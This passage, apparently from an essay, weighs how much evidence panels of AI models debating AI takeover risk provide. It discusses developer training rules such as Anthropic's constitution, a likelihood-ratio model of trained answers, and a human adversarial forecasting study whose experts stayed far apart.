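Brown's *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* defends the opposite view, that some thought experiments provide knowledge that doesn't depend on observation. The standard example is Galileo's, which refutes the assumption that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones by showing that it leads to a contradiction. If the assumption were true, a light ball tied to a heavy one should slow it down, but the two together are heavier and should fall faster. Even if Brown is right about cases like this, they offer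 little support for a verdict on premise 5, because neither permanent loss of control nor recovery leads to a contradiction.

### When the debate is about AI

The debaters have another limitation on questions about AI, because their developers have views about how models should discuss the subject and sometimes train them accordingly.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the most detailed example. It sets out the character that the company wants Claude to have, and the company uses such documents in training. Several passages bear on common debate questions:

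- On consciousness and ethics, it describes Claude's moral status as "deeply uncertain".
- On AI risk, it ranks a global takeover, by AI systems or by people using them, among the most catastrophic outcomes. It is "reasonably optimistic" about a future with advanced technology if power stays about as widely distributed as it is today.
- On Claude itself, it asks Claude not to assume that fears about AI "necessarily apply to Claude", and suggests that Claude may be able to prove them wrong.
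- On contested political and social questions, it asks for balanced information by default, though businesses that use Claude can switch this off, for instance to practise debating.

Anthropic acknowledges that it inevitably shapes Claude's self-perception and that it has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it encourages. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. A panel of models from different companies can therefore include debaters trained under different sets of rules.

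These rules may be sensible, but they make some answers less informative. If training leads a model to call its moral status uncertain, it will probably do so whether or not it has moral status, so the answer has a likelihood ratio close to one.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simple model. Suppose training fixes the answer as yes in a share t of replies, and in the rest the model answers yes at the earlier rates of 60% and 50%. The likelihood ratio of a yes is

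[t + 0.6(1 − t)] / [t + 0.5(1 − t)].

| Share of replies fixed by training | Likelihood ratio of a yes | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 23.1% |
| 50% | 1.07 | 21.1% |
| 90% | 1.01 | 20.2% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 20.0% |

In this model, by contrast, a "no" can only come from replies that training didn't fix, so its likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 whenever t is below 100%. An answer that goes against a language model's training can therefore be more informative than one that follows it, but the reader first has to rule out simpler causes, such as an instruction to play a part.

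Nobody has measured t for questions about AI risk, and it probably varies greatly between questions. The constitution doesn't prescribe a probability for premise 5. Claude voted for dystopia in one AI Roundtable session and against a takeover in another, so its training evidently doesn't produce the same outlook every time. A trained answer could still be informative if the developer chose it because of good evidence. Even then, several copies of the model repeating the answer would add nothing to the developer's evidence.

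An organiser can look for this influence by asking each debater the same question about its own developer's systems and about a rival's. If Claude's answer is that Claude is less likely than GPT to resist shutdown, and GPT gives the opposite answer, at least one answer reflects something other than the facts. The organiser can also report which published rules apply to the question, so that readers can recognise answers that closely follow them.

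### Reasons to ask the models anyway

Models can still be useful for speculative questions, because the alternative is usually human judgement, which has its own problems. Many of the most trusted writers on strategy and the future work only from public material, which they read widely and analyse carefully, and models can do a growing share of that work. Few of these writers have a measured record, whereas anyone can test a model on hundreds of resolved questions, check whether it contradicts itself and repeat the tests after each new release. A model can also be useful without outperforming the best human thinkers, since it might find in minutes a consideration that a busy person would never have reached.

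This is a strong case for using models to find arguments and for testing them as forecasters, but a weaker one for trusting their verdicts on premise 5, because the available tests cover questions that resolve soon or have a known answer. *TASTE* had to use expert opinion as the standard, and even the best model often disagreed with it. Human experts also lack feedback on the distant future, so their verdicts aren't automatically more trustworthy.

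### How far human experts moved

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) reports on a careful human version of such a debate. In this adversarial collaboration, 22 people with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 worked together to find out why they disagreed. The median probability was 20% in the concerned group, who were all specialists in the field, and 0.12% in the sceptical group, who were mostly superforecasters.

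Neither group moved substantially towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 with answers that would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty.

To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208. If each yes vote had a ratio of 1.2, that would take about 29 independent votes, since 1.2²⁹ ≈ 198. No panel in the studies of shared errors came close to that many independent votes. A sceptic who moved to 20% because six models voted yes would be treating the vote as far stronger evidence than any measured track record supports.

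Informed people, some sceptical and some concerned about AI risk, discussed it at length, and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than a hundred. They may have been stubborn rather than good at weighing the arguments, but their disagreement is a useful comparison for a panel of models that becomes unanimous after two rounds. The models' quick agreement is more likely to reflect shared training or conformity than a decisive argument that the experts missed. If there is such an argument, it should be in the transcript, where both the sceptics and the concerned can examine it.

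The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe harm meant a major fall in population, very low wellbeing or extinction. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm would come and what form it would take. A panel of models could help locate disagreements like this by proposing nearer-term questions and estimating how much each answer would change its forecast. People on both sides could then judge whether those answers would change their own minds, without having to trust the panel's verdict.
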